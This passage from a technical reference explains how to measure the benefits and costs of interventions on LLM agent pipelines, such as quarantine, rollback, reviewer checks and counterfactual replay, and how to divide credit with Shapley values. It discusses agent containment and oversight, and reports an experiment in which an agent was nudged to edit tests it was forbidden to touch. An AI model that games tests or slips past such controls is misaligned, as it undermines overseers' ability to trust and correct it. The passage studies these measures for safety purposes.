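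The experiments compared AIRLOCK with controls in two existing tools for connecting agents, Google's A2A and LangGraph. A run counts as clean if no affected action reaches a protected target after the alert, even if harm occurred before it.

| Control | Clean runs | Kept work (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
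| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Both columns are needed to compare the interventions. Blocking the faulty output kept all the healthy work but contained no faults. Cancelling everything contained every fault but left no tasks finished. A safety team that reported only containment would rate cancelling everything as highly as AIRLOCK.

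AIRLOCK's two modes differ less than their medians suggest. In paired runs, the optimised cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the benefit seems to come from the record of which agents read what. In a separate comparison of 54 runs, a simpler version that traced the fault and held only affected outputs and actions was clean every time. It kept a median of 94% of healthy work and sent 7 control messages per run, against 26.5 for the optimised cut. Stopping every task downstream of the fault in the planned workflow, whether or not it had used the faulty output, kept only 38%.

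The optimised cut kept 100% of healthy work in all ten runs of one demanding test, where affected agents kept taking unplanned actions and starting new tasks. Full quarantine kept 54%. But in 1,860 simulated pairs with this kind of spread, the optimised cut kept 0.76 points less work than full quarantine, although slightly more of its runs were clean.

An agent that keeps running is useful only if its output is still good. In a test with language models, a planner read a false calendar booking and passed it to agents that prepared meeting rooms. Full quarantine stopped the user's assistant from answering any of six questions. The optimised cut kept it running, and it answered five of them correctly. In another test, a faulty schedule had already entered an assistant's shared memory when the alert arrived. The optimised cut protected the lamps that the assistant controlled, but the assistant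 then gave about 33 wrong answers per run and no correct ones, because the operator had not marked its replies as protected.

### Why a rollback that finishes every task can still be expensive

A rollback restores a checkpoint saved before the fault and runs the later steps again. In the LangGraph tests, the system with rollback eventually completed a median of 100% of healthy tasks, and runs with late alerts took only 7% longer than runs without a fault. However, the system ran 111 tasks again and repeated 25 outside actions. This repetition is easy to miss in the completion and time figures, but it shows up in the low figure for kept work.

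Restoring the checkpoint loses so much work because the checkpoint covers the whole graph. Suppose six branches have each done ten minutes of work since the checkpoint, and only one used the faulty output. Restoring the checkpoint discards all sixty minutes of work, including fifty that the fault didn't affect. Stopping only the affected branch would discard ten minutes.

Restoring the saved state takes very little time. *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's actions so that it can undo them together, needed a median of 4 milliseconds to do this, which accounted for 2.9% of measured recovery time. Rerunning the failed step and checking that the task could continue took up most of the rest. Shorter task times can be misleading. When Cordon rejected risky groups of actions, average task time fell by 7.5% because the agents never reached the later steps.

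Repeating an action in the outside world is a different kind of problem, because more computation can't undo it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe to Resume?* that a checkpoint restores parts of the agent system but not the outside world. If an agent sends a payment after the checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of it and may pay again. Unlike a second payment, switching on a lamp twice does no harm, so a count of repeated actions is a poor measure of the damage.

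A partial rollback can also combine states that never existed together. Some coding tools can restore files and task history separately. In the tax program example, the coder's files might return to an old version while the manager keeps the message that all tests passed. The manager could then deliver a program that nobody has tested. The pipeline can avoid this by also restoring the results that depend on those files, or by running the tests again.

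The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes undoing a stored fact, compensating for a partly finished workflow, and undoing an action in the outside world. Few of the systems it covers can do any of these, and undoing outside actions is the rarest. If an action can't be undone, the only option is to stop it beforehand, even if other agents have to wait.

Rollback can still be the most efficient option when it goes back only a short way. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways to recover after a tool failed. After an early failure, repeating only the interrupted turn used 22.5% less energy per successful goal than resuming. After a late failure, it used 20.2% less than restarting. A pipeline could get a similar benefit by saving a checkpoint for each branch at every handoff, as long as no other branch has already used the discarded output.

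### Wrong alerts and late records

Every run in AIRLOCK's main comparisons received a correct alert that named the source of the fault, so the results include no false alarms. They also leave out much of the harm a false alarm would do, because AIRLOCK assigns no value to affected work, and kept work counts only healthy tasks.

Suppose an alert on the researcher's notes pauses the coder, who has 20 minutes of work left, and the tester, who has 10. An unrelated agent continues with 60 minutes of documentation. If the notes are wrong, only the documentation is healthy work, and 100% of healthy work is kept. If the notes are correct, all 90 minutes are healthy, and the same stops keep 67%. If three in every ten alerts were false alarms, the average would be 90%.

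A team could include the risk of false alerts in the minimum-cut formula. If an alert has probability q of being false, pausing an agent with w minutes of supposedly affected work loses q × w minutes of healthy work on average. At q = 0.3, pausing the coder would lose 6 minutes of healthy work instead of none, which might make withdrawing a permission the better choice.

The workers in the main comparisons were also scripts that followed a fixed plan, so they couldn't abandon a correct answer after an interruption, as the language models in the retry experiments did, or look for another way to finish. The meeting-room tests used language models from six deployments, and no wrong protected action went through after the alert in either mode. But the researchers planted those faults too and triggered the alert at a fixed time.

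AIRLOCK can raise some alerts itself. Its built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which agents exceeded their permissions or resource limits. They can't detect a wrong tax rate in a permitted message, so a pipeline would need another detector for that, which would raise false alarms of its own.

An alert may also identify a downstream symptom rather than the original fault. In 36 runs, Zhan and colleagues gave AIRLOCK and two simplified versions only such a symptom, and the systems started containment from there. Of these runs, 27 were clean. All nine failures came from the workflow in which the manager's original plan was wrong, because other branches had used the same plan. In the tax program example, an alert on the coder's program could similarly leave the tester working from the wrong notes.

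Even a correct alert can mark too much as affected, because the record shows what an agent read but not whether the material made any difference. In a document-editing test with three commercial coding agents, an outdated text reached a reviewer three times, and AIRLOCK marked 11 of the 22 messages on the agents' shared board as affected. It also treated an agent as newly affected when that agent read the faulty text to repair it. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting people clear repaired outputs, which would add human time to the intervention cost.

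The system also depends on receiving its records quickly. In a test with 63 agents, the central log fell behind by 27 to 91 seconds in a typical run, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. Average kept work was still between 89% and 98%, because healthy tasks continued while the affected actions went through.

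## Randomising interventions within a run

Most of the experiments described so far switched a whole set of interventions on or off for an entire run. This measures the total effect of an intervention policy, but not the effects of its parts. In the tax program example, such an experiment can't show whether retrying the researcher's notes helped more than retrying the coder's program, or whether one retry made the other unnecessary. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* notes the same limitation in ordinary trials of health apps, which evaluate the whole programme but give little information about its components.

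If each run gets only one random choice, randomising more runs doesn't show which steps made the difference. For example, the evaluation platform Arena picks an agent's main model at random for each session of live use and compares the outcomes. This estimates only the model's effect on the whole session.

### Why logs give the wrong answer

Without randomisation, a comparison of logged runs in which a check fired with runs in which it didn't is biased, because checks fire more often on runs that are already going badly.

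Suppose 50 of 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard. Without a retry, the pipeline succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, and a retry raises both rates by 10 percentage points. The check triggers a retry on 10 easy tasks and 40 hard ones.

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a retry | 10 of 10 | 16 of 40 | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Without a retry | 36 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 39 of 50 (78%) |

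Retries seem to lower success by 26 points, although they raised it by 10 on both kinds of task. More logs would not remove this bias. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) describe a log in which payment always comes before shipment. Payment may authorise the shipment, or some hidden event may trigger both. They show that if such hidden causes exist, a model fitted only to logs retains some error in predicting the effects of interventions.

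Comparing only tasks of equal difficulty would correct the results in the table above, but it is not enough when one intervention affects the next. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (Vansteelandt and Joffe, 2014) illustrates the problem with a drug for anaemia in dialysis patients. Doctors give higher doses to patients with worse anaemia, who are also sicker, so a fair comparison of later doses has to take anaemia into account. But earlier doses have reduced the anaemia, so comparing only patients with equal anaemia hides part of the benefit of those doses.

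The same thing happens if retrying the notes lowers the risk score of the coder's program, and that score decides whether the check also retries the program. Comparing only programs with equal scores hides the benefit that the first retry had by lowering the score. It can also create a false difference, because a program that still has a high score after a retry of the notes probably came from an unusually hard task.

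### Interference between two reviews

Suppose a wrong tax rate spoils 30% of runs in the tax program example, and other problems spoil another 20%. A reviewer can correct the rate in the notes or in the program, and one correction is enough. The success rates are then:

| | Program not reviewed | Program reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Notes not reviewed | 50% | 80% |
| Notes reviewed | 80% | 80% |

Let Y(a, b) be the success rate, where a is 1 if the reviewer checks the notes and 0 if not, and b is the same for the program. The reviews do not interfere if checking the notes adds the same amount in both columns:

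Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

Here the left side is 30 points and the right side is 0, so there is interference. An on/off test would show only that success rises from 50% with no reviews to 80% with both. It would give the same result if each review independently added 15 points, or if the review of the notes alone added all 30.

Statisticians often use "interference" to mean effects between participants in a trial, as when one person's vaccination protects another. The equivalent for agents would be one run affecting another, which is a separate problem from effects within a run.

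### A coin toss at every step

*Microrandomized trials* (2015) describes a method from health research for separately measuring the effects of the parts of a programme delivered by phone app. In a micro-randomised trial, the app randomly sends or withholds a prompt, often hundreds of times per participant. Across many participants, this produces many different combinations of prompts. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) extended the analysis from short-term responses to outcomes at the end of a trial. In a trial of suggestions to be more active, earlier suggestions had a larger effect on participants' final habits than later ones.

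Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, applied this design to AI agents. In two of their three experiments, the intervention was a review of the agent's tool calls by a stronger model. Each run proceeds as follows:

1. The agent proposes one or more tool calls, such as looking up a customer or cancelling an order.
2. The software holds the proposal and records everything that has happened so far.
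3. A random draw, equivalent to a fair coin toss, decides between review and direct execution. The reviewer can approve the proposal, replace it with a single call, or put a question or reply to the user.
4. The run continues, and the next proposal gets its own coin toss.
5. When the run ends, the software scores the outcome.

The coin toss doesn't depend on how well the run is going, so among proposals with the same history, those that get a review differ from the others only by chance. An earlier review may change what the agent does next, and even how many proposals it makes, but every new proposal still gets a fair toss.

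### Three quantities

Sawarni and colleagues start from the effect of a single intervention, which they call a blip:

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | H = h]

Here h is the recorded history up to the decision, and π is the policy for all later decisions. Y(1; π) is the final outcome if the system intervenes now and then follows π, and Y(0; π) is the final outcome if it doesn't intervene now but still follows π afterwards. E is the average. The blip includes all later effects of the decision.

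They average these effects over a group of decisions G, such as all proposals to cancel an order, as they occur in the randomised runs. This gives two of their three quantities, and the last one compares complete policies:

- The effect when later interventions stay random, τ(G; g), is the average of b(h; g) over G, where g is the coin-tossing policy.
- The effect when no interventions follow, τ(G; 0), is the average of b(h; 0) over G.
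- The policy gain, Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(π₀), is the average outcome of a policy that intervenes at every decision in G and nowhere else, minus the average outcome of never intervening.

In the tax program example, reviewing the notes adds 30 points if nobody reviews the program afterwards and nothing if someone does. If a coin toss decides whether to review the program, reviewing the notes adds 15 points on average. Reviewing both gains 80 − 50 = 30 points over never reviewing, but a team that measured each review alone and added the results would expect 60.

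With a fair coin, each review is worth 15 points, and the two values add up to the true gain of 30. This holds for two steps that every run reaches, but not in general. If three reviews could each correct the rate, each would matter only when neither of the others took place. Each would then be worth a quarter of 30, or 7.5 points, for a total of 22.5. Shapley values always add up to the true gain.

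The measured effect also depends on the probability of intervening. If the reviewer checked the program in 90% of runs, reviewing the notes would be worth only 3 points. Qian describes the same pattern in health trials, where prompts can become less effective when they follow each other closely, so the measured effect of each prompt shrinks as a trial sends more of them. A result measured when a fair coin decides each intervention therefore doesn't directly apply to a system that intervenes rarely.

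A team may also want to know whether to drop the review of the notes from a policy that always reviews the program. To find out, the team sets π to that policy, and in the example the formula gives 0. This isn't one of the three quantities that Sawarni and colleagues report.

### Inverse probability weighting

The effect with later interventions random is the easiest of the three to estimate, because the later decisions in the data already follow the right policy. Inverse probability weighting divides each outcome by the probability of the choice that the coin made. If p is the probability of intervening, A is 1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, and Y is the outcome, the estimate is the average of

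A × Y / p − (1 − A) × Y / (1 − p)

If the system intervenes on 10% of decisions, each outcome after an intervention counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar decisions without an intervention. If a fair coin decides whether to intervene, outcomes with and without an intervention have equal weight. In the tax program example, runs with a review of the notes succeed 80% of the time. Runs without a review succeed 65% of the time, the average of 50% and 80%, so the difference is 15 percentage points, as expected.

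Sawarni and colleagues use an augmented version, which also predicts each outcome from the history. Good predictions make the estimate less noisy. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are bad, because the experimenters know the true probability of each intervention.

Weighting can also estimate the effect when no interventions follow, but only from runs in which the coin flips prevented all later interventions. In the two-step example, that is half of the runs. With ten later decisions, it is one run in 1,024, so an experiment with 2,280 runs would have only about two usable runs.

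### Structural nested mean models

A structural nested mean model can use all the runs because it assumes a formula for how the size of a blip depends on the history. Estimation then works backwards from the last decision, removing the effect of each intervention from the outcome.

In the tax program example, the model starts with the review of the program. It finds an effect of 30 points in runs without a review of the notes and 0 in runs with one. After subtracting these effects, it compares runs with and without a review of the notes and finds a difference of 30 points. Subtracting that too gives the success rate that each kind of run would have had without any reviews:

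| Reviews in the run | Observed success | Removed for program review | Removed for notes review | Without reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Notes only | 80% | 0 | 30 | 50% |
| Program only | 80% | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| Both | 80% | 0 | 30 | 50% |

The same method can estimate the value of any policy that depends on the recorded history. It adds the effect of each intervention that the policy would have made but the coin didn't, and subtracts the effect of each one that the coin made but the policy wouldn't have:

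V(π) = E[Y + ∑ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) × b(Hₜ; π)]

The sum covers every decision t in a run, and π(Hₜ) is 1 if the policy would intervene there and 0 if not.

The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed formula. Suppose the model in the example leaves out whether the notes were reviewed. It will then assign every review of the program the average effect of 15 points, and the estimated gain from reviewing only the notes will also be 15 points instead of 30. Collecting more runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

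For their customer service experiment, Sawarni and colleagues used a formula with 24 inputs, including the proposed tool, whether an earlier call had failed, and whether an earlier review had changed a proposal. The formula allowed each input's effect to differ between four phases of a run. In a pipeline, the inputs would also have to describe the work of other agents, such as whether the tester has already started on the old program.

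Both methods need every relevant choice to have some chance of occurring, and both assume that one run doesn't affect another. The coin toss guarantees that interventions don't depend on hidden features of the run. Only the structural model needs the right formula for the effects.

### Where review helped

The customer service experiment used the retail tasks of τ-bench. The agents were GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the reviewer was GPT-6 Luna. Each agent attempted 228 tasks ten times, for 2,280 runs. These are the effects of review on task success, with later reviews random:

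| Agent | Proposed calls | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Identifying the customer | Positive |
| | Retrieving order details | Positive |
| | Cancelling an order | Positive, 95% interval above zero |
| | Changing items in an order | Positive, 95% interval above zero |
| | Changing the payment method | Interval includes zero |
| | Looking up products | Interval includes zero |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | All calls that only read data | Close to zero |
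| | Retrieving account details | Positive, 95% interval above zero |

The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 show that an average can hide where an intervention helps. A team that looked only at the average for all reading calls might have stopped reviewing them altogether, even where review helped.

Sawarni and colleagues also checked the structural model directly. They picked nine policies, each of which reviewed only one type of call, and ran GPT-5 nano 456 times under each. The direct results and the structural model's estimates both showed gains for all nine policies, with overlapping 95% intervals for each policy. The direct estimate fell inside the structural model's interval for eight of the nine.

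This result is encouraging, but the test is not strict. With 456 runs per policy and a success rate near 50%, a direct estimate of the gain has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the check could miss moderate errors in the model. The saving in runs is clearer. The direct test took 4,104 runs for nine policies, not counting the runs without review, while one set of 2,280 randomised runs produced estimates for all nine policies and for the single reviews.

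The second experiment used ToolSandbox, in which the agent operates a simulated phone. The outcome was a score that gives partial credit for incomplete tasks. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls related to time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls that build a timestamp from a date and time raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

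The timestamp result could easily be a chance finding. Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of calls, and the intervals aren't adjusted for that many comparisons. Even if review had no effect anywhere, about two or three of 49 such intervals would exclude zero. The interval for timestamps corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, far above the 0.001 threshold under a standard correction for 49 comparisons. Sawarni and colleagues recommend using such results to choose targets for a separate trial.

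Much of the benefit in both experiments may come from the reviewer being more capable than the agents. GPT-5 nano ran with minimal reasoning and Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort, while the reviewer used high reasoning effort. Sawarni and colleagues point out that the agents are relatively small and that effects may shrink as agents improve.

### Where interventions did harm

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that review can harm performance at some decisions, but they don't identify a tool for which it clearly did. For calls that convert seconds into hours and minutes, which GPT-5 nano rarely made, the intervals included both substantial harm and substantial benefit. The design of the review step could itself cause harm, because the reviewer can't look at the database or the phone's hidden state, and if it rejects a set of several calls, it can replace them with only one.

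The third experiment tested an intervention meant to be harmful. On coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts to pass a set of tests, some of which contradicted each other. After each of the first five failures, a coin toss determined whether the agent received a neutral message or one encouraging it to break the rule against editing the tests. The outcome was whether the software detected a violation by the end of the run. The analysis covered 1,218 runs.

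| When the message arrived | Increase in violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| With under 50% of tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| With 80% or more, but not all, passing | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The agent seems more susceptible when it is close to passing. The evidence on timing is weaker. Treating the two timing estimates as independent gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 13 points for the difference between them.

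Interference may also explain part of that difference. Up to four more coin tosses can follow the one after the first failure, so some runs that got a neutral message at first got a harmful one later and broke the rule anyway. This reduces the measured effect of the first message. No messages can follow the one sent after the fifth failure, so its measured effect isn't reduced in this way. The first message on its own might therefore do more harm than the measured 3.3 points.

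All three experiments measured only the final result, not the resources the interventions used. But the method works for any numerical outcome, so a team could analyse the same runs with total tokens or total waiting time as Y. This would show, for example, whether an early review saves more computation later in the run than it uses.

### Runs that affect each other

All of these runs involved a single agent. In a pipeline, a run would be one full execution, and the software could randomly decide whether to intervene on each agent's output. This design allows the agents to affect each other in any way, because the final outcome includes those effects. The history for each decision would have to include what every agent had produced by then.

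An intervention in one run can also affect other runs. Suppose the tax pipeline saves corrected tax rates in a memory that later runs share. A review in one run then also helps later runs that have no review. In the extreme case, runs with and without a review both succeed 80% of the time, so the estimated effect of review is zero, even though the success rate would fall to 50% if no runs were reviewed.

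Shared reviewers cause the opposite problem. If reviewing one run makes another wait, an experiment that reviews half of all outputs will underestimate the delays under a policy that reviews everything.

Sawarni and colleagues assume that such effects don't occur, and Qian makes the same assumption for health trials without a social element. One remedy is to give each group of runs its own memory and reviewers, and randomise whole groups to different intervention rates. But ten groups of 200 runs provide much less information than 2,000 independent runs.

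The confidence intervals in Sawarni and colleagues' retail study, like those in the RestartSmart experiment, treat repeated attempts at the same task as independent, so they may be too narrow when applied to new tasks.

### How many runs rare interventions need

An intervention can be rare because the system seldom chooses it or because the occasion for it seldom arises. For the first kind, a formula from Vansteelandt and Joffe shows how precision depends on the probability of intervening. If that probability is the same for every history, the variance of the estimated effect is about

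σ² / (n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of decisions, σ² is the variance of the outcome, and p is again the probability of intervening. Suppose about half of all runs succeed, each run has one decision, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. It would need roughly this many decisions:

| Probability of intervening | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,100 |
| 10% | 8,700 |
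| 2% | 40,000 |

Good predictions of the outcome would reduce these numbers. Deciding whether to intervene by a fair coin flip is the most efficient choice, but it may lead to far more interventions than the final system would make. If interventions interfere with each other, this changes their effect.

For the second kind of rarity, where few runs reach the decision, the number of runs needed grows in proportion. If a decision arises in only one run in 20, the experiment would need about 63,000 runs even with a fair coin. More decisions per run help less than they might seem to, because they all share one final outcome. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources*, the protocol for a trial with only two decisions per visitor, notes that the trial's statistical power depends mainly on the number of visitors.

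Real safety checks fire rarely. With blocks in about 10% of sessions, as at Gusto, a team would need about 31,000 sessions to detect a 5-point effect of the first block. It would also have to let half of the actions it would normally block go ahead, which is unacceptable if they might be dangerous. Health trials deal with this by excluding some moments from randomisation, such as when a participant is driving, and the app sends no prompts then. A team could likewise randomise only low-risk alarms, or only in a test environment, but the results would not cover the alarms it left out.

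Pooling similar decisions reduces the number of runs needed but can hide differences between them, as with Claude Haiku 5.5's reading calls. Pooling data from different models is even riskier. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, sent agents a helpful hint at a fixed point in a security task and compared it with an uninformative message of the same length. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the hint raised the share of runs that found a key piece of information from 65.5% to 95.4%. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint lowered that share. A team that replaces the model behind one of its agents may therefore have to repeat its randomised runs.

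## Replaying recorded runs to divide credit and cost

Counterfactual replay starts from a run that has already happened, so it can show whether a particular block caused a particular failure, whereas randomised experiments estimate only average effects. The software restores the state saved just before a chosen step, changes that step, reruns everything after it many times, and compares the outcomes.

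### Returning to a saved point

Suppose a check rejected the researcher's notes in the tax program example, the researcher wrote a second set, and the user received a faulty program. To find out whether the retry caused the fault, a team restores the pipeline to its state just before the check's decision. The team then runs the remaining steps 50 times with the first notes let through and 50 times with a retry. If 40 runs succeed with the first notes and 25 with a retry, the retry lowered the chance of success by an estimated 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

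The team has to replay both branches because the recorded failure was partly due to chance. Comparing the 40 successes in 50 with only the recorded failure would make the retry appear to cause an 80-point loss. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes paired replays for single agents, in which the system returns to the same snapshot twice, takes the original action once and an alternative once, and finishes both branches.

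*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a general tool for this, also designed for single agents. It can resample a decision from the same model, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that point on. A team studying a safety check would force the check's decision. Shah looks for the cause of a failure mainly by resampling, which doesn't require anyone to specify what the agent should have done.

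### Why an irrelevant step can seem to matter

Redrawing a step also redraws every step after it. Suppose the manager names a project folder, the researcher looks up the tax rates and gets them right half the time, and the coder always copies them exactly. In the recorded run, the rates were wrong and the program failed.

| Step redrawn | What runs again | Replays that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Folder name | Naming, research, coding | 50% |
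| Research | Research, coding | 50% |
| Coding | Coding | 0% |

The folder name doesn't affect the program, but redrawing it still rescues half the runs because the researcher then gets another chance to find the right rates.

Shah's rule is to pick the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the example this is the research step, since failure is certain once the coder has the wrong rates. Replaying both branches also solves the problem, because if the team keeps the original folder name and reruns everything after it, half of those runs succeed too, so the difference is zero.

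Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves that in a similar four-step chain, an irrelevant step and the decisive one always have the same apparent effect. Mahale fixes this by reusing the random draws from the recorded run, so later steps change only in response to the altered step. The irrelevant step's effect is then exactly zero.

The two remedies can disagree. In Mahale's chain, the last step copies an earlier retrieval 90% of the time. Shah's rule picked the last step in all 60 test draws, but fixing the random draws showed that the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the 60. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became inevitable, while fixing the random draws finds the step whose choice made the difference.

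Redrawing also misses consistent mistakes. If the researcher misreads the same table every time, redrawing never changes the notes, and the measured effect is zero even though the notes caused the failure. Mahale recommends reporting how often each redraw changed the action, since a measured effect of zero is uninformative if the action never changed.

A third kind of replay keeps the later actions fixed. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes one step from a successful run and repeats the remaining actions as recorded. In a simulated household task, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. Removing the visit to the countertop meant it could no longer take, clean or place the knife, while removing the visit to the sink prevented only the cleaning. This method shows which later actions depend on a step, but it can overstate the step's effect on success because a real agent could respond to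 the missing step.

### Dividing a loss between two checks

Replays or complete runs can show how much success a pipeline loses under each combination of checks. Suppose the results for two checks, A and B, are:

| Checks switched on | Success rate | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 |
| A only | 70% | 10 |
| B only | 72% | 8 |
| Both | 68% | 12 |

There are at least three ways to state what each check costs:

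| Method | A | B | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each check alone | 10 | 8 | 18 | How much would this check lose in a pipeline without the other? |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 2 | 6 | How much would removing this check recover if the other stayed? |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 12 | How should the total loss be shared? |

Leave-one-out removes one check at a time from the complete set. Removing A raises the success rate from 68% to 72%, and removing B raises it to 70%.

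The Shapley value averages over the orders in which a team could add the checks. A adds a loss of 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 7. B adds 8 or 2, an average of 5. The values always add up to the total, because the added losses do so in every order. For n checks, the Shapley value of check i is

φᵢ = ∑ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [L(S ∪ {i}) − L(S)]

L(S) is the loss when the checks in S are switched on, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out check i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the checks in S come before i.

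A team deciding whether to remove check A should use leave-one-out. If it relied on the Shapley value, it would expect to recover 7 points but would get only 4. The Shapley value is useful when two departments each own a check and have to account for the 12 lost points between them, because leave-one-out would leave half of that loss unassigned.

Shah tested a Shapley estimate on a small simulated process with a known answer, in which the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Those two steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received about 0. The values summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91. Redrawing each step separately and adding up the effects gave more than the true total. In another test, where one of three steps was decisive, Shah's latest-step rule identified it. These tests show that the calculations work on simple processes, but not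 how well the method works on real agents.

### Redundant causes and joint causes

Leave-one-out gives no useful division when either of two causes would have been enough. The checks on the notes and the program at the start of this reference blocked the same ten runs, so removing either one recovered nothing. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, study this problem in systems whose agents jointly cause an accident. Their method looks for a smallest set of changes that would have prevented the outcome, and gives each member of the set a degree of responsibility:

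ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

|X| is the number of commands that have to change, and |W| is the number of others that the analysis has to hold at what actually happened. If two checks would each have stopped a run, preventing the loss means changing both, so each has a degree of ½. Before reporting a cause, the system replays the events with the proposed changes.

The table compares the methods for a single lost run. The second row matches the earlier example, where two deferrals together made a run miss its deadline but neither would have done so alone.

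| Situation | Each check alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either check is enough to lose the run | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Only both together lose it | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to the total, so a team can't use them to divide a budget. Unlike Shapley values, they do distinguish the two situations. A team can save the run in the second row by removing either check, but in the first row it has to remove both.

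Du and Chen tested Audita on a pipeline of language models that solved mathematics problems, with faults planted in some runs. Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values, 0.408 for replaying single changes and 0.589 for a language model that read the transcript. The comparison favours Audita because the reference answers use its own definition of responsibility, including rules about each agent's duties. Without those rules, Audita did no better than replaying single changes.

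Another of their tests used simulated accidents for which no agent was responsible. Audita assigned no blame, but language models judging the accidents identified an agent as responsible every time, even though the prompt allowed the answer "none". The same problem arises in studies of intervention cost, because some tasks would fail with or without the checks.

### Dividing tokens, waiting and discarded work

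The same calculations work for any drawback that a team can measure for a whole run, such as delay. Suppose check A holds one subagent's output for 20 minutes and check B holds another's for 15, and the two subagents work in parallel. The checks delay the manager by 20 minutes. Removing only A would save 5 minutes, and removing only B would save none. The Shapley values are 12.5 minutes for A and 7.5 for B. If the subagents worked one after the other, the delay would be 35 minutes, and every method would assign 20 to A and 15 to B.

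The same redundancy can occur with discarded work. If either of two checks alone would force the coder to throw away the same 30 minutes of work, each has a Shapley value of 15 minutes, but removing only one saves no time. A team could also use Shapley values to divide the loss of kept work after a stop order.

Computation is easy to record but harder to attribute to its cause. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) proposes a ledger that lists resources, money and risk separately for each event in a run. The ledger shows which event used the resources, but an earlier event may have caused that use. Suppose a safety check triggers a retry that uses 2,000 tokens and produces vaguer notes, so the coder needs 10,000 more tokens. The ledger would list the 10,000 under the coder. Comparing replays of the run with and without the retry would let an evaluator attribute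 them to the check.

A check can also reduce computation, because a run it stops early uses fewer tokens. Teams should therefore divide each cost separately and report it next to the loss of success.

### Repairing failed runs

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to repair failures of single agents. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the system works out what would have followed from each. If any correction leads to success, the system counts the step as responsible and keeps the smallest successful edit. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

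| Tasks | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| Programming (MBPP) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| Difficult web questions (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| Medical web research (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |

These rates probably overstate how often replay can find and repair a cause. On the two kinds of web task, a language model predicted the outcome of each correction instead of rerunning the search. A manual audit of 30 repairs for each kind of task lowered the estimates to 19.9% and 38.4%. The model that proposed corrections also saw the right answer, and withholding it reduced the result on SealQA Hard by 21 points. In the programming row, the reported 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, which is more than the 947 tasks.

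Some repairs may also have happened by chance. The repeated baseline runs showed that agents often solve a task on a second attempt without any correction, and here each step had three chances. The main comparison did not include a plain rerun. One of its alternatives, in which the model criticised and revised its own answer, repaired 80.3% of the programming failures, although with larger edits.

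Recording runs in enough detail to replay them lowered accuracy. On the mathematics problems, the agent that logged each step in a fixed format solved 75.0%, while the same model answering freely solved 88.1%. The repairs raised the logging agent's score only to 88.1%, the same as the model answering freely.

A team could adapt the method to safety checks by replaying a failed run with one intervention cancelled at a time and looking for a cancellation that makes the run succeed. The team would also have to replay successful runs, because failed runs can reveal interventions that caused a failure but not those that prevented one. Studying only failures would therefore make every check look harmful.

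### The result depends on the change and the connections

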